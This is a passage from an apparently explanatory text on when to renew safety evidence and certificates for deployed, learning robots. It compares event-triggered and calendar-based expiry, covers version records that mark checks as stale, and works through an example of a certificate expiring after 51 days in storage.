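Some engineers want to renew evidence after specific events instead of on fixed dates. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists events that can invalidate a claim about a deployed robot, including fine-tuning, firmware updates, recalibrated sensors, new payloads, new users and incidents. A small change may need only a few targeted tests, while a new body or new physical abilities may require a full evaluation.

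Knowing when to renew a guarantee requires good records. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes recording which versions of each component a check covered, and marking the check as stale when any of those components changes. For example, if the 100-step robot gets new tyres, its measured slip rates and every satisfaction probability computed from them become stale. A proof that the policy network never chooses a speed above 1 metre per second remains valid, because it doesn't depend on the tyres. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that evidence can be reused only while its statistical bounds are still valid, which new data can also affect. Both rules are proposals, and neither catches a change that nobody records.

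*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, argues that a certification date means little for a robot that learns on site, since the robot may be substantially different after 90 days. It therefore proposes that a robot's authorisation depend on its current performance and lapse when the evidence no longer supports it. This works well when the evidence arrives quickly, but rare failures may take months to show up in performance figures.

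Calendar renewal is wasteful when nothing has changed and too slow when something changes suddenly, but it doesn't depend on detecting a change. Suppose the robot spends 60 days in storage while other machines wear down the floor. No component has changed, and the monitor has raised no alarm because there were no runs to monitor. At ρ = 0.00001, however, the certificate for a requirement of 0.90 expired after 51 days, so the robot needs a new test before it goes back to work.

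A sensible rule combines the two, so that the certificate expires at its maximum age, or earlier if an alarm occurs or a component it depends on changes. Test results that agree with the old certificate can extend it, but a lack of alarms is not strong enough evidence to do so. The rule still depends on ρ for changes that neither the records nor the monitor reveal. If the team has no basis for choosing ρ, the expiry date is a policy choice, like the four or five years in the AI Act, and the team shouldn't present it as part of the proof.
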